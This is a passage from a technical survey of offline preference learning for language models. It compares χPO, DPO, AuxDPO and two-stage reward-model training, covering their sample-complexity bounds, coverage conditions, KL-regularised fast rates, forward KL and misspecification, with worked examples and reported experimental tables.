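The first bracket concerns only π°. In the second, the reward error grows with the square root of C(π̂) and the penalty grows linearly in C(π̂), so the bracket never exceeds s²/(2τ), whatever policy the learner returns. A KL penalty alone can be as small as the logarithm of C(π̂), and the bracket then has no useful upper bound.

#### The experiments

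Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a baseline, with standard errors over three seeds.

| τ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% (1.3) | 55.8% (2.1) |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% (0.6) | 50.3% (0.8) |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% (1.6) | 38.0% (0.7) |
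| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% (1.6) | 14.7% (3.9) |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% (2.3) | 3.4% (1.5) |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% (0.8) | 0.5% (0.2) |

The difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise at DPO's usual setting of τ = 0.05 and one pass, but long training or a weak penalty does much less damage to χPO. The paper claims robustness over a hundredfold range of τ, but the two values in the table differ by only one order of magnitude. χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy at the same τ, as expected from a stronger penalty. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would better show whether the form of the penalty matters or only its strength.

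### Preferences that no reward function explains

The guarantee relies on the Bradley–Terry model. If preferences can run in cycles, there may be no best response, and the usual goal is a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of a minimax winner is not enough to find one. They construct two problems in which the reference policy covers a winner with a density ratio of at most 2. For any method and any number of comparisons, the average duality gap is at least 1/8 on one of the two. (The duality gap measures how badly the learned policy fares against its strongest opponent, and it is zero for a minimax winner.)

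Suppose the data contain only responses A and B, which each win half of their comparisons. A third response, C, never appears. In one world, C always beats B but beats A only a quarter of the time, so A is the winner. In the other world, A and B swap roles, so B is the winner. The data look the same in both worlds. The safest policy gives each response a third of the time, but some opponent still beats it 58% of the time.

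Without a reward function, the value of A depends on its opponents, so a learner has to know how A fares against every possible opponent, including those missing from the data. Huang and colleagues therefore give an iterative version of χPO that requires a stronger coverage condition. Roughly, every policy must have a near-best opponent that the reference policy covers.

### Work from 2026

Two papers at ICLR 2026 study preferences between sequences of actions, mainly for robot control. In *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhou (2026) replace the confidence sets of Zhan and colleagues with penalties on the distance from the maximum-likelihood reward and transition models. Their algorithm alternates between finding the worst models under these penalties and improving the policy against them. It needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, and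 Wang and Zhou describe it as the first tractable method of its kind that does not assume known transitions.

Their bound includes a coverage term for the algorithm's intermediate policies, so it is not purely a single-policy guarantee. This term multiplies the error in the transition model. It disappears in text generation, where there is no such error because each new token is appended to the text so far. The novelty matters less in text generation for the same reason.

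The penalty on the reward must have a weight of order C, where C is again a coverage coefficient of π°. The penalty grows in proportion to the reward error, so if its weight is below C, the error in the estimate for π° can exceed the penalty, and the proof gives no bound that shrinks with n. Liu and colleagues instead use the squared error in their argument, so a poor choice of η only worsens the constants.

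Kang and Oh's newer method instead fits a reward by maximum likelihood, fits a value function to that reward and acts greedily. It too needs on the order of 1/ε² samples, but the data must cover every policy that the value functions can produce. Their pessimistic method from 2025 needed coverage of only one policy, but its bound for unlabelled trajectories was of order 1/ε⁴. On robot tasks with 500 or 1,000 labels, the newer method was more successful and more stable, even though it lacks the single-policy guarantee.

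*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build sets that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. The method trains a pilot DPO model on part of the labels, then measures how improbable the remaining labels are under the pilot. This gives a threshold for deciding which labels are plausible on a new pair. If only one label is plausible, the method infers a lower bound on how often the favoured response wins. It then trains a final policy on unlabelled pairs, under the least favourable preference probabilities consistent with these sets.

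Suppose the allowed error rates are 3% for labels and 30% for reward gaps. The ratio is 0.1, so on a pair with one plausible label the favoured response must win at least 90% of the time, and the training target is exactly 90%. If both labels are plausible, the target is 50%, and this is common when labels are noisy. If every pair had a reward gap of 1, the lower-reward response would be preferred in 27% of labels, and sets that miss only 3% of labels could contain just one label on at most 11% of pairs.

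The upper bound on regularised regret has a term that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the number of unlabelled pairs. But the bound's coverage coefficient ranges over all policies in the class, so the method lacks the main benefit of pessimism. A matching lower bound shows that the method's caution can leave a bias that more unlabelled pairs do not remove. With rankings of six responses and the Qwen3-8B model, the method's pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. Its prediction sets for rankings improved more clearly, averaging 2.8% smaller than DPO's at the same target rate of containing the true ranking. Smaller sets are more informative, but their size does not measure regret.

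### Tuning constants and the policy class

The single-policy guarantees assume constants that nobody knows. The best τ for χPO depends on C(π°), the coverage of a policy that the learner has yet to find. A τ proportional to 1/√n can be set without knowing C(π°) and still works against every π°, but regret then grows with C(π°) instead of its square root. If C(π°) is 100, reaching the same regret takes a hundred times as many comparisons as with the best τ. Huang and colleagues prove that when the policy class comes from a class of rewards, some τ achieves the better rate for all comparison policies at once, but they say it is unclear how to choose that τ from data.

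In practice, engineers try several values and ask a judge to compare the results. This is reasonable, but the judgements are new labels on responses from the trained policies, so the procedure is no longer strictly offline. Estimating one setting's win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 judgements. The wide range of τ over which χPO did well in the summarisation test is therefore more useful in practice than the optimal rate.

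The assumption about the policy class is harder to meet. The class must contain the optimal policy for the chosen penalty, and that policy changes with τ. A large network makes this more plausible but also increases log|Π|. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has log|Π| of about 10¹⁰, which makes the bound meaningless for any realistic dataset. A useful bound would need a complexity measure that reflects what training changes.

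Even with ideal tuning and the right class, the guarantee is useful only for policies fairly close to the reference policy. Like the largest density ratio, C(π°) is at least the exponential of KL(π° ‖ π_ref), which tends to grow with response length. With 170,000 comparisons, and ignoring every other factor in the bound, √(C(π°)/n) is below 0.05 only if C(π°) is below 425, which requires a KL divergence of at most 6. A policy that draws 400 responses from the reference policy and keeps the best one meets this condition, since it makes no response more than 400 times as likely. The DPO models in the HyPO experiments are far from meeting it.

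## KL regularisation and the faster rate

Pessimistic methods are guaranteed to reach regret ε with on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. If regret includes the KL penalty, on the order of 1/ε can be enough. The difference comes from the shape of the penalised objective near its maximum, as a problem with two responses shows.

### Curvature near the optimum

Take a prompt with two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards g and 0. If the policy picks the better one with probability p, the penalised objective is

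J(p) = p·g − τ[ p log(2p) + (1 − p) log(2(1 − p)) ].

The KL-regularised objective peaks at p⋆ = σ(g/τ). Its slope there is zero and its second derivative is −τ/(p⋆(1 − p⋆)), so changing p by a small Δ in either direction lowers the objective by about τΔ²/(2p⋆(1 − p⋆)). The expected reward p·g is linear in p, so the same change shifts it by gΔ.

If the learner's estimate of the gap is off by e, its policy moves by about p⋆(1 − p⋆)·e/τ. Substituting this for Δ gives

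regularised regret ≈ p⋆(1 − p⋆) · e²/(2τ),

change in expected reward ≈ p⋆(1 − p⋆) · g · e/τ.

A larger τ increases the curvature of the objective, so the loss in the objective from a given change in the policy is proportional to τ. But the policy also changes less in response to a given reward error, so the squared change is proportional to 1/τ². Multiplying the two gives the factor of 1/τ in the first formula.

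With n direct comparisons of the two responses, e is typically of order 1/√n. For g = 1 and τ = 0.5, 400 comparisons give an average regularised regret of about 0.0013 and a typical change in expected reward of 0.024. Increasing the number of comparisons to 40,000 reduces the regret by a factor of 100, to 0.000013, but reduces the change in expected reward only by a factor of 10, to 0.0024.

At τ = 1, the average regularised regret is about 1/(2n) regardless of the gap. The optimal policy then picks each response as often as labellers prefer it, and the fitted policy matches the observed win rate. Below τ = 1, the average regret is largest when the responses are tied, at about 1/(2τn).

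### The general version, and single-policy coverage

For any number of responses, Taylor's theorem gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = Var_γ[r − r̂] / (2τ).

Here π̂ is the optimal policy for the estimated reward r̂. The variance is computed within each prompt, over responses drawn from a policy π_γ, and then averaged over prompts. The policy π_γ is optimal for some blend (1 − γ)r + γr̂ of the true and estimated rewards. Zhao and colleagues prove a slightly looser version, with the mean squared error in place of half the variance. Adding the same amount to the estimated reward of every response to a prompt does not change the variance, and comparisons cannot determine that amount anyway. The formula also applies to DPO, because DPO returns the optimal policy for its own implicit reward.

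The mean squared error over the data falls like 1/n, so the regularised regret does too, provided the data cover π_γ. Because π_γ depends on the labels through r̂, an analysis from 2024 assumed coverage of every policy. In February 2025, Zhao and colleagues removed this assumption by using a pessimistic estimate r̂ that, with high probability, never exceeds the true reward r. As the blend moves from r towards r̂, the policy shifts away from the responses whose rewards r̂ underestimates most. The mean squared error under π_γ is therefore largest at γ = 0, where π_γ is π⋆, so coverage of π⋆ is enough.

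The earlier three-response example shows that overrating a response can cause far more regret than underrating it by the same amount. The rewards were 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy gave the worst response 1% of the time, and τ was 0.5. Overrating the worst response by 5 produces a regularised regret of 3.3. Underrating it by 5 produces a regret of only 0.00016, because π⋆ hardly ever gives that response.

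The resulting sample count is of order D² log N/(τε). The number log N measures the size of the reward class and is about d, up to logarithms, for linear rewards. To define D², take the largest squared difference between two reward functions at a response, relative to their mean squared difference over the data, and average it over the responses of π⋆. The lower bound is of order

C log N · min{ 1/(τε), 1/ε² },

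where C is the single-policy density ratio. So the dependence on ε is right, but the coverage coefficients differ. For linear rewards D² equals d even when π⋆ is the reference policy itself, so the upper bound grows like d² in a case where C is 1.

These theorems are for scalar rewards. An appendix extends them to Bradley–Terry comparisons, with the same 1/(τε) factor in the upper and lower bounds. The theorem for comparisons is also stated with C in place of D² where C is smaller, which would close the gap between the bounds. However, the printed proof ends with the D² version, and the paper's conclusion lists the mismatch as an open problem.

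Zhao and colleagues also study penalties that are strongly convex in the density ratio, such as the χ²-divergence in Huang and colleagues' χPO. With these penalties, the number of samples needed is of order log N/(τε), with no coverage coefficient and no need for pessimism, for both scalar rewards and comparisons. Such a penalty limits how much a reward error can change the policy, in proportion to the reference probability, so errors matter only as much as they do under the reference policy. Coverage still matters, however, because the stronger penalty also keeps π⋆ close to the reference policy, and regret is measured against this π⋆. When Huang and colleagues compare their policy's reward with that of an arbitrary policy, the arbitrary policy's coverage coefficient reappears.

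### Greedy estimates from comparisons

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, control π_γ without pessimism. They fit a reward to comparisons by maximum likelihood and use it unchanged. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy for any of them makes each response at most e^(1/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does. Data from the reference policy therefore cover every policy the method could return. When the policy class consists of exactly these optimal policies, the method is the same as DPO, so this is the fast-rate result closest to practice.

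The number of samples needed is again of order 1/ε, but Ji and colleagues list the bound with a factor of e^(1/τ)/τ, which is about 15 at τ = 0.5 and 220,000 at τ = 0.1.

The exponential reflects a real weakness of greedy learning, not just a loose step in the proof. In Huang and colleagues' four-response example, the data may contain no comparison that includes either of two rare responses, one of which is the best. With n = 1,000 and τ = 0.05, a greedy learner that favours the wrong one has a regularised regret of 0.96, while a learner that penalises both has a regret of 0.16.

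The greedy guarantee also holds for preferences that no reward function can represent. Huang and colleagues found that coverage of a minimax winner is not enough for such preferences. Wu, Yang and colleagues analyse a game in which the policy's opponent is also subject to a KL penalty, so the opponent's best reply also stays within a factor of e^(1/τ) of the reference policy.

### Where the fast rate stops helping

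The curvature argument is useful only while reward errors are small relative to τ. With a very weak penalty, the policy almost always picks the response with the higher estimated reward, and if that response is the worse one, the regret can be as large as the full reward gap. In the two-response problem, the regularised regret is at most the smaller of e²/(8τ) and |e|. Since e is of order 1/√n, the first bound, which gives the 1/n rate, is the better one only when τ is above order 1/√n.

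Ji and colleagues worked out both regimes in May 2026 for scalar rewards, when each of m prompt–response pairs has its own reward. For the pessimistic method of Zhao and colleagues, up to logarithms, they prove a regularised regret of order

- mC/(τn) if τ is above √(mC/n);
- √(mC/n) if τ is below it.

They also prove lower bounds of the same order in both regimes, so the number of samples needed for a regularised regret of ε is of order mC/(ε · max(ε, τ)). The earlier analysis gave a count about m times larger for problems of this kind. Because m is extremely large for text, the result is useful for showing how the sample count depends on τ and C, but not for estimating dataset sizes.

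The two lower bounds use different kinds of hard problem. When τ is large, π⋆ gives every response a fair share of probability, so a learner has to estimate all the rewards and its errors add up. When τ is small, the hard problems have many responses tied for best. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over k responses, a third of which are tied for best by a small margin. Even a weak KL penalty makes π⋆ spread its probability over all the tied responses, so C is only about 3. The unavoidable regret is still of order √(k/n), whereas the earlier constructions, which have a single best response, would have given √(C/n).

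To see the crossing in numbers, write K for the product of the coverage coefficient and the size of the reward class, and let K = 200, as with C = 2 and 100 features. For a target of ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms:

| τ | K/(τε) | K/ε² | Count that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2 million | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 200,000 | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
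| 0.001 | 20 million | 2 million | 2 million |

The fast and slow rates cross at τ = ε. For a fixed dataset of n comparisons, this is τ = √(K/n), which is 0.034 when n = 170,000 and K is about 200. At DPO's common setting of τ = 0.1, a dataset of that size is in the fast regime only if K is below 1,700, which with 100 features requires C to be below 17.

### Forward KL

The penalty so far is KL(π ‖ π_ref), known as reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the policies and charges τ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows without limit as π drops a response that the reference policy gives. The optimal policy is then

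π⋆(y|x) = τ · π_ref(y|x) / (λ(x) − r(x, y)),

where λ(x) exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to one. Consider again two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0. At τ = 0.5, forward KL gives the better response 81% of the time and reverse KL 88%. At τ = 0.1, forward KL still gives the worse response 4.8% of the time, while reverse KL gives it less than 0.005%.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (May 2026) proves the result in its title for scalar rewards. The usual argument fails for forward KL in two places. First, forward KL has little curvature in directions that involve rare responses, and its guaranteed curvature is proportional to the smallest reference probability, so a generic curvature argument would again require all-policy coverage. Second, the step that replaces π_γ by π⋆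 fails. With reverse KL, the error under π_γ can only shrink as γ grows, but with forward KL the derivative of this error in γ is a weighted skewness of the reward errors, which can have either sign even when every estimate is too low.

The replacement avoids intermediate policies. Let w⋆ = π⋆/π_ref, let u = 1 − π̂/π⋆ for each response, and let S be the regret on the forward-KL objective. For a single prompt, the proof starts from two facts:

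S = τ · E_ref[−u − log(1 − u)] and S ≤ E_π⋆[(r − r̂)·u].

The first is an identity. The second holds because π̂ is optimal for r̂. With z = 2w⋆(r − r̂)/τ, doubling the second fact gives 2S ≤ τ · E_ref[z·u]. The Fenchel–Young inequality then splits the product z·u into a part that depends only on u and a part that depends only on z:

z·u ≤ [−u − log(1 − u)] + [z − log(1 + z)].

Averaged under the reference policy and multiplied by τ, the first bracket is S itself. Subtracting it from both sides leaves S ≤ τ · E_ref[z − log(1 + z)]. Pessimism makes z nonnegative, so the remaining bracket is at most z²/2, and

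S ≤ (2/τ) · E_π⋆[w⋆ · (r − r̂)²].

Only π⋆ appears on the right-hand side. The extra w⋆ increases the sample count, which is of order C·D² log N/(τε), or C²m/(τε) when every prompt–response pair has its own reward. The lower bound of m/(τε) comes from problems with a uniform reference policy, so nobody knows whether the extra factor of C is necessary. As with reverse KL, the method also has a 1/ε² guarantee that does not depend on τ, and a lower bound for two responses confirms that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

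### Which results hold for comparisons

The table gives the counts up to constants and logarithms.

| Analysis | Feedback | Enough samples | Necessary samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, main theorems | scalar rewards | D² log N/(τε) | C log N · min{1/(τε), 1/ε²} |
| Zhao and colleagues, appendix | comparisons | D² log N/(τε) | C log N/(τε) for small ε |
| Wu, Yang and colleagues, greedy | comparisons | e^(1/τ) log N/(τε) | – |
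| Ji and colleagues | scalar rewards | mC/(ε · max(ε, τ)) | the same |
| Forward KL | scalar rewards | C·D² log N/(τε) | m/(τε) |

The fast rate for comparisons is therefore well established under reverse KL, at least when the reward class contains the true reward and the reference policy generated the data. Wu, Thareja and colleagues also prove it for private labels, assuming coverage of π⋆ only and with an added factor for the flipped labels. However, the sharpest account of the regimes in τ is for scalar rewards rather than comparisons, and for forward KL with comparisons, the best guarantee that the forward-KL paper cites is still of order 1/ε².

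### Small regularised regret, low reward

A faster rate does not necessarily mean a better model. Comparing a strong KL penalty with a weak one shows this in the earlier example of two responses with rewards 1 and 0.

| τ | Estimated gap | Probability of the better response | Regularised regret | Shortfall from the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none (untrained reference policy) | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
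| 5 | 1.0 (correct) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.083 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 (correct) | 0.99995 | 0 | 0.00005 |

The third policy is based on an estimate that recovers only a fifth of the gap, and it has the largest regularised regret in the table. Its reward is still far higher than that of the policy that solves the τ = 5 problem exactly.

Raising τ lowers the limit on regularised regret even for the untrained reference policy, whose earlier limit of 1/(8τ) has the same factor of 1/τ as the fast bound K/(τn). The fast bound is 8K/n times that limit at any τ, so raising τ lowers the bound without the learner learning any more from the data. Converting the fast bound into one on reward alone also weakens it. With K = 200, n = 170,000 and τ = 0.1, the fast bound is 0.012, but Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the reward regret against π⋆ is at most 0.24.

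Wu, Thareja and colleagues concede in a remark that their bound is tighter than an earlier one of order 1/√n, "but on a different objective function". They argue that evaluation should use the function that the algorithm optimises. This argument is convincing if the KL penalty represents something people want, such as fluency or skills that the reward does not measure, but much weaker if the penalty is only a training device. Kang takes the opposite view and uses temperature-zero regret, which depends only on the response that the fitted reward ranks highest.

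### Tests

Most of the evidence for the fast rate comes from small simulations. Zhao and colleagues tested their methods on simulated problems and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On problems with two responses, regularised regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. Worse coverage increased this regret under KL regularisation but had no effect under χ² regularisation. The greedy method has been tested only in simulation, where it did about as well as more elaborate methods.

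Wu, Thareja and colleagues trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 38,821 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data. They fitted a reward model to randomly flipped labels and trained the policy with PPO at τ = 0.1. The last column gives the number of ordinary labels equivalent to the flipped ones, calculated with their own formula.

| Method | Win rate | Equivalent ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|
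| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.538 | – |
| Private method, ρ = 0.1 | 0.530 | 97 |
| Private method, ρ = 0.5 | 0.554 | 2,300 |
| Private method, ρ = 2 | 0.607 | 22,500 |
| DPO on the original labels | 0.704 | 38,821 |

Win rates rise with the equivalent number of labels, as the theory predicts. However, they do not measure regularised regret, and three privacy levels at one dataset size are not enough to test a 1/n rate. The loss of labels also does not obviously explain why the private method trails DPO by ten points at ρ = 2, where it still has the equivalent of 58% of them. The paper suggests that the pessimistic correction also weakened the learning signal. Running the same pipeline on unflipped labels would separate the two explanations.

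## When the model class cannot express the best policy

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the policy class contains π⋆, the policy whose implicit reward is the true reward. Without that assumption, part of the regret no longer shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Let π̂ be the policy that DPO learns from n comparisons, π_∞ the policy it approaches as n grows, and π_c the policy in the class with the highest penalised objective J. Regularised regret then splits into

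J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − J(π_c)] + [J(π_c) − J(π_∞)] + [J(π_∞) − J(π̂)].

The last bracket is estimation error, which shrinks with more data. The other two make up misspecification error. Only a richer class can reduce the first bracket, J(π⋆) − J(π_c). The middle bracket, J(π_c) − J(π_∞), is the loss from settling on the wrong member of the class even with unlimited data, and it depends on the method. Most of the dispute between DPO and two-stage training under misspecification is about this loss.

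### What DPO converges to

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out the limit π_∞. Suppose labellers compare pair i of responses n_i times. Let p_i be the true probability that they prefer the first response, and q_i(θ) the probability according to the policy's implicit reward. The expected DPO loss is proportional to

Σ_i n_i · [ H(p_i) + kl(p_i ‖ q_i(θ)) ].

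H(p_i) is the entropy of the label, which does not depend on the policy, and kl(p_i ‖ q_i(θ)) is the KL divergence between the true and fitted label probabilities. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that its class can express, weighting each pair by the number of times it appears in the data. If the class contains π⋆, every divergence can be zero at once and the weights don't matter. Otherwise, improving the fit on one pair worsens the fit on another, and the comparison counts determine how DPO balances these errors.

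### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The starting policy is uniform. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. (The original paper writes θ with the opposite sign.) Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are τθ, −τθ and 0, so C's implicit reward is always halfway between those of A and B, whereas its true reward is below both of theirs.

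Suppose the data contain 50 comparisons of B with C for every five of A with B and five of A with C. B usually beats C, but any policy in the class that ranks B above C must also rank A below C. The best fit is τθ = −0.40.

| Pair | Share of comparisons | True probability that the first wins | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | 83% | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| A against B | 8% | 0.73 | 0.31 |
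| A against C | 8% | 0.88 | 0.40 |

DPO puts A and B in the wrong order, and also A and C, because those pairs carry little weight. The next table shows the resulting policies at τ = 1, along with AuxDPO, the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose. The paper reports the rewards for DPO and AuxDPO, and the other values follow from the definition of J.

| Policy | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Expected reward | Regularised regret |
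|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| DPO, uneven counts | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| DPO, equal counts | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| AuxDPO, either counts | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.19 |
| Two-stage training, accurate reward | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 0.15 |
| π⋆ (outside the class) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 0 |

With uneven counts, DPO ends up with less reward than it started with. Of its regularised regret, 0.15 comes from the limits of the policy class and the other 0.31 from DPO's choice within the class. Collecting more labels in the same proportions makes this error more likely. With 60 comparisons, the estimate of τθ has a standard error of about 0.22 and has the correct sign about 3% of the time. With 6,000, the standard error is 0.02 and the sign is almost never correct. The direction reverses only if the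 proportions change. With five comparisons for each pair involving A, DPO moves towards A as long as there are fewer than about 18 comparisons of B with C.

With an accurate reward, two-stage training cannot produce a policy with lower expected reward than the starting policy. The starting policy is in the class and has zero penalty, so the maximum of the penalised objective is at least the starting policy's expected reward. The trained policy's expected reward equals that maximum plus its penalty. Once the reward is accurate, the comparison counts do not affect the result.

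The difference between the two methods depends largely on the reward model being accurate. If the reward model also had to place C halfway between A and B, it would fit the same −0.40, and two-stage training would return DPO's policy. DPO's failure also depends on the uneven counts. A uniform reference policy that generated its own pairs would compare all three equally often, and DPO would then raise the reward. The harmful mix must therefore come from another source, which is plausible for public datasets that pool responses from several models. The failure occurs despite good coverage, since every response has a starting probability of one third. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that even the global coverage condition of Song and colleagues is not sufficient for DPO.

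### Adding free offsets to the reward

AuxDPO adds a trainable offset δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of each response in the DPO loss, and fits the offsets together with the policy. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the labels and leave the policy where it was, so they must satisfy

E_ref[ δ(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0,

where the gradient is with respect to the policy's parameters.

This condition comes from expanding J around the reference policy. To leading order, the best parameters are

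θ_ref + (1/τ) · F⁻¹ · E_ref[ r(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x) ],

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the curvature of the KL penalty at the reference policy. A change in the reward that satisfies the condition leaves these parameters unchanged. To the same order, the true reward is the implicit reward of π_c plus an offset of this harmless kind. The joint fit can therefore match every preference probability exactly, and the counts stop mattering.

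In the example, the gradient is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C, so the condition requires A and B to have the same offset. The offsets can lower C relative to both, but the gap of 1 between A and B has to come from the policy. That gives 2τθ = 1, or τθ = 0.5.

The guarantee holds only for sufficiently large τ, where the expansion is accurate. At τ = 10, AuxDPO's θ is 0.050 and the best value is about 0.053. At τ = 1, the two values are 0.5 and 1.0, which is why AuxDPO scores 1.20 in the table and two-stage training scores 1.42. At τ = 0.1, they are 5 and 20, although both policies then give A more than 99% of the time.

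A bigger difficulty appears with real data, where the method has one offset for each of the 2n responses and the condition is a set of d equations, one per trainable parameter. If d is at least 2n and the gradients are linearly independent, every offset must be zero, and AuxDPO is just DPO. In that case, by the same linear approximation, DPO can already give the training responses any implicit rewards, so there is no misspecification on the training pairs to repair. This may well be true of full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on a few hundred thousand comparisons. Gopalan and colleagues replace the exact condition with a penalty on each batch and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero, but the theory does not explain why that version should work.

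It did work in their tests, though. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The model answered 25.4% correctly before preference training.

| Method | After training on general preference data (UltraFeedback) | After training on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
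| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

DPOP is a variant of DPO with an extra term that favours giving preferred responses a higher probability. In other runs, Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter. They describe AuxDPO's lead in these runs as significant. This fits the theory, because those model classes are much more restricted. AuxDPO reserved about 81 GiB of memory on most processors, compared with 26 GiB for DPO. The tests do not include two-stage training, so it is not known whether AuxDPO gets close to the policy it is meant to imitate.

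### Which class is too small

Whether DPO or two-stage training performs better depends on which model class is misspecified. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on J with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains π⋆ | equal | DPO at least as good |
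| Policy class does not | two-stage at least as good | either can win; equal if both classes express the same rewards |

Two mirror-image examples illustrate the off-diagonal results. The first uses the same one-parameter policy class, but with rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and equal counts. The comparisons of A with C push θ up exactly as much as those of B with C push it down, so DPO stays at the uniform policy for every τ and gives C a third of the time. Two-stage training with the true reward concentrates on either A or B, and at τ = 0.1 it gives C less than 0.01% of the time. DPO's failure here does not require an unusual mix of pairs. The second example applies the halfway restriction to the reward model instead and allows every policy. The fitted reward is then constant, so two-stage training returns the starting policy, while DPO finds π⋆.

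On-policy DPO changes the weights of the projection, because new pairs come from the current policy. When both classes are equally restricted, it can beat both offline DPO and two-stage training. In the example of Gopalan and colleagues at τ = 0.1, a first round with equal counts gives θ = 4.3. The policy then nearly always produces A, so almost every informative pair in the second round compares A with C. With unlimited labels, that round gives θ of about 19, close to the best value of 20. But on-policy sampling does not always help. In the symmetric example, the policy stays uniform, and Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can still do worse than two-stage training even with a sampler designed to make its gradient approximate that of J.

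They also argue that a policy class is more likely to fall short than a reward class of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response. A language model has to choose each token, and the optimal choice depends on the value of the unfinished text,

q(prefix) = τ log E_ref[ exp(q(prefix plus next token)/τ) ],

which works backwards from the reward of the finished response. The policy must therefore encode both the reward and what the reference policy would probably write next. This may explain why OpenAI could train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters.

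Shi and colleagues tested the predictions by training a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on safety preferences, using three random seeds. Two-stage training beat on-policy DPO when half of the policy's blocks were frozen and the true reward was available, but DPO did better when the reward model was restricted and the policy was fully trainable. The first comparison favours two-stage training, because its perfect reward model was the same scoring model that defined the true reward.

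### How many comparisons each method needs

Unlimited data hide any difference in sample complexity. In 2024, Nika and colleagues bounded the regret of both methods when the reward is linear in d_R features and the policy log-linear in d_P features. They measured regret against the policy with the highest reward. Each bound includes up to τ · KL(π_opt ‖ π_ref) for the penalty, where π_opt is that policy. Leaving out coverage factors and logarithms, the remaining terms are

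- √(d_R/n) for two-stage training;
- d_P/(τn) for DPO, once n is large enough.

With n = 170,000 and d_R = 100, the two-stage term is 0.024. At τ = 0.1, DPO's term is 0.006 if d_P is also 100, and 0.059 if d_P is 1,000. A smaller τ reduces the regret added by the penalty but increases DPO's term, whereas the bound for two-stage training holds even at τ = 0. The best balance for DPO is τ of order √(d_P/n), which makes its term the same order. DPO then needs about d_P/d_R times as many comparisons as two-stage training for the same guarantee.

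The dependence on dimension in this comparison is more believable than the dependence on n. At a fixed τ, the formulas give DPO a rate of 1/n and two-stage training a slower rate of n^(−1/2). But if the reward and the policy use the same features and the reference policy is log-linear, the two methods return the same policy from the same data, so the difference in rates must come from the proofs. Shi and colleagues likewise find no difference in sample complexity in this linear case, and Wu, Yang and colleagues have since proved a 1/n rate for regularised regret with a reward fitted by maximum likelihood.

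Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that is nonlinear and differs from its best linear fit by up to ξ. Two-stage training then has an extra regret term of 2ξ that no amount of data removes. For DPO the extra term is the smaller of 2ξ and a multiple of τ · KL(π_c ‖ π⋆), which they propose to shrink by lowering τ. The theorem allows for a weak reward model but still assumes that the policy class contains an optimal policy, and the result can fail without that assumption. The three-response example violates it. There, τ · KL(π_c ‖ π⋆) is below 0.00001 at τ = 0.1, yet with the uneven counts and unlimited data, DPO has a regularised regret of about 1.0.

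Shi and colleagues look for a difference in sample complexity when both classes contain the truth and have the same dimension. In their task a response has two tokens, and only k of the d features of the first token affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. DPO cannot, because its weights for the first token must also include the value of the likely second tokens, which generally depends on all d features. The bounds on the mean squared error of the reward gaps, up to constants, are

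| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model, at most k nonzero weights | k log d/n |
| Reward model, penalty on the sum of absolute weights | √(k log d/n) |
| DPO | d/n, and no better once n is of order d² |

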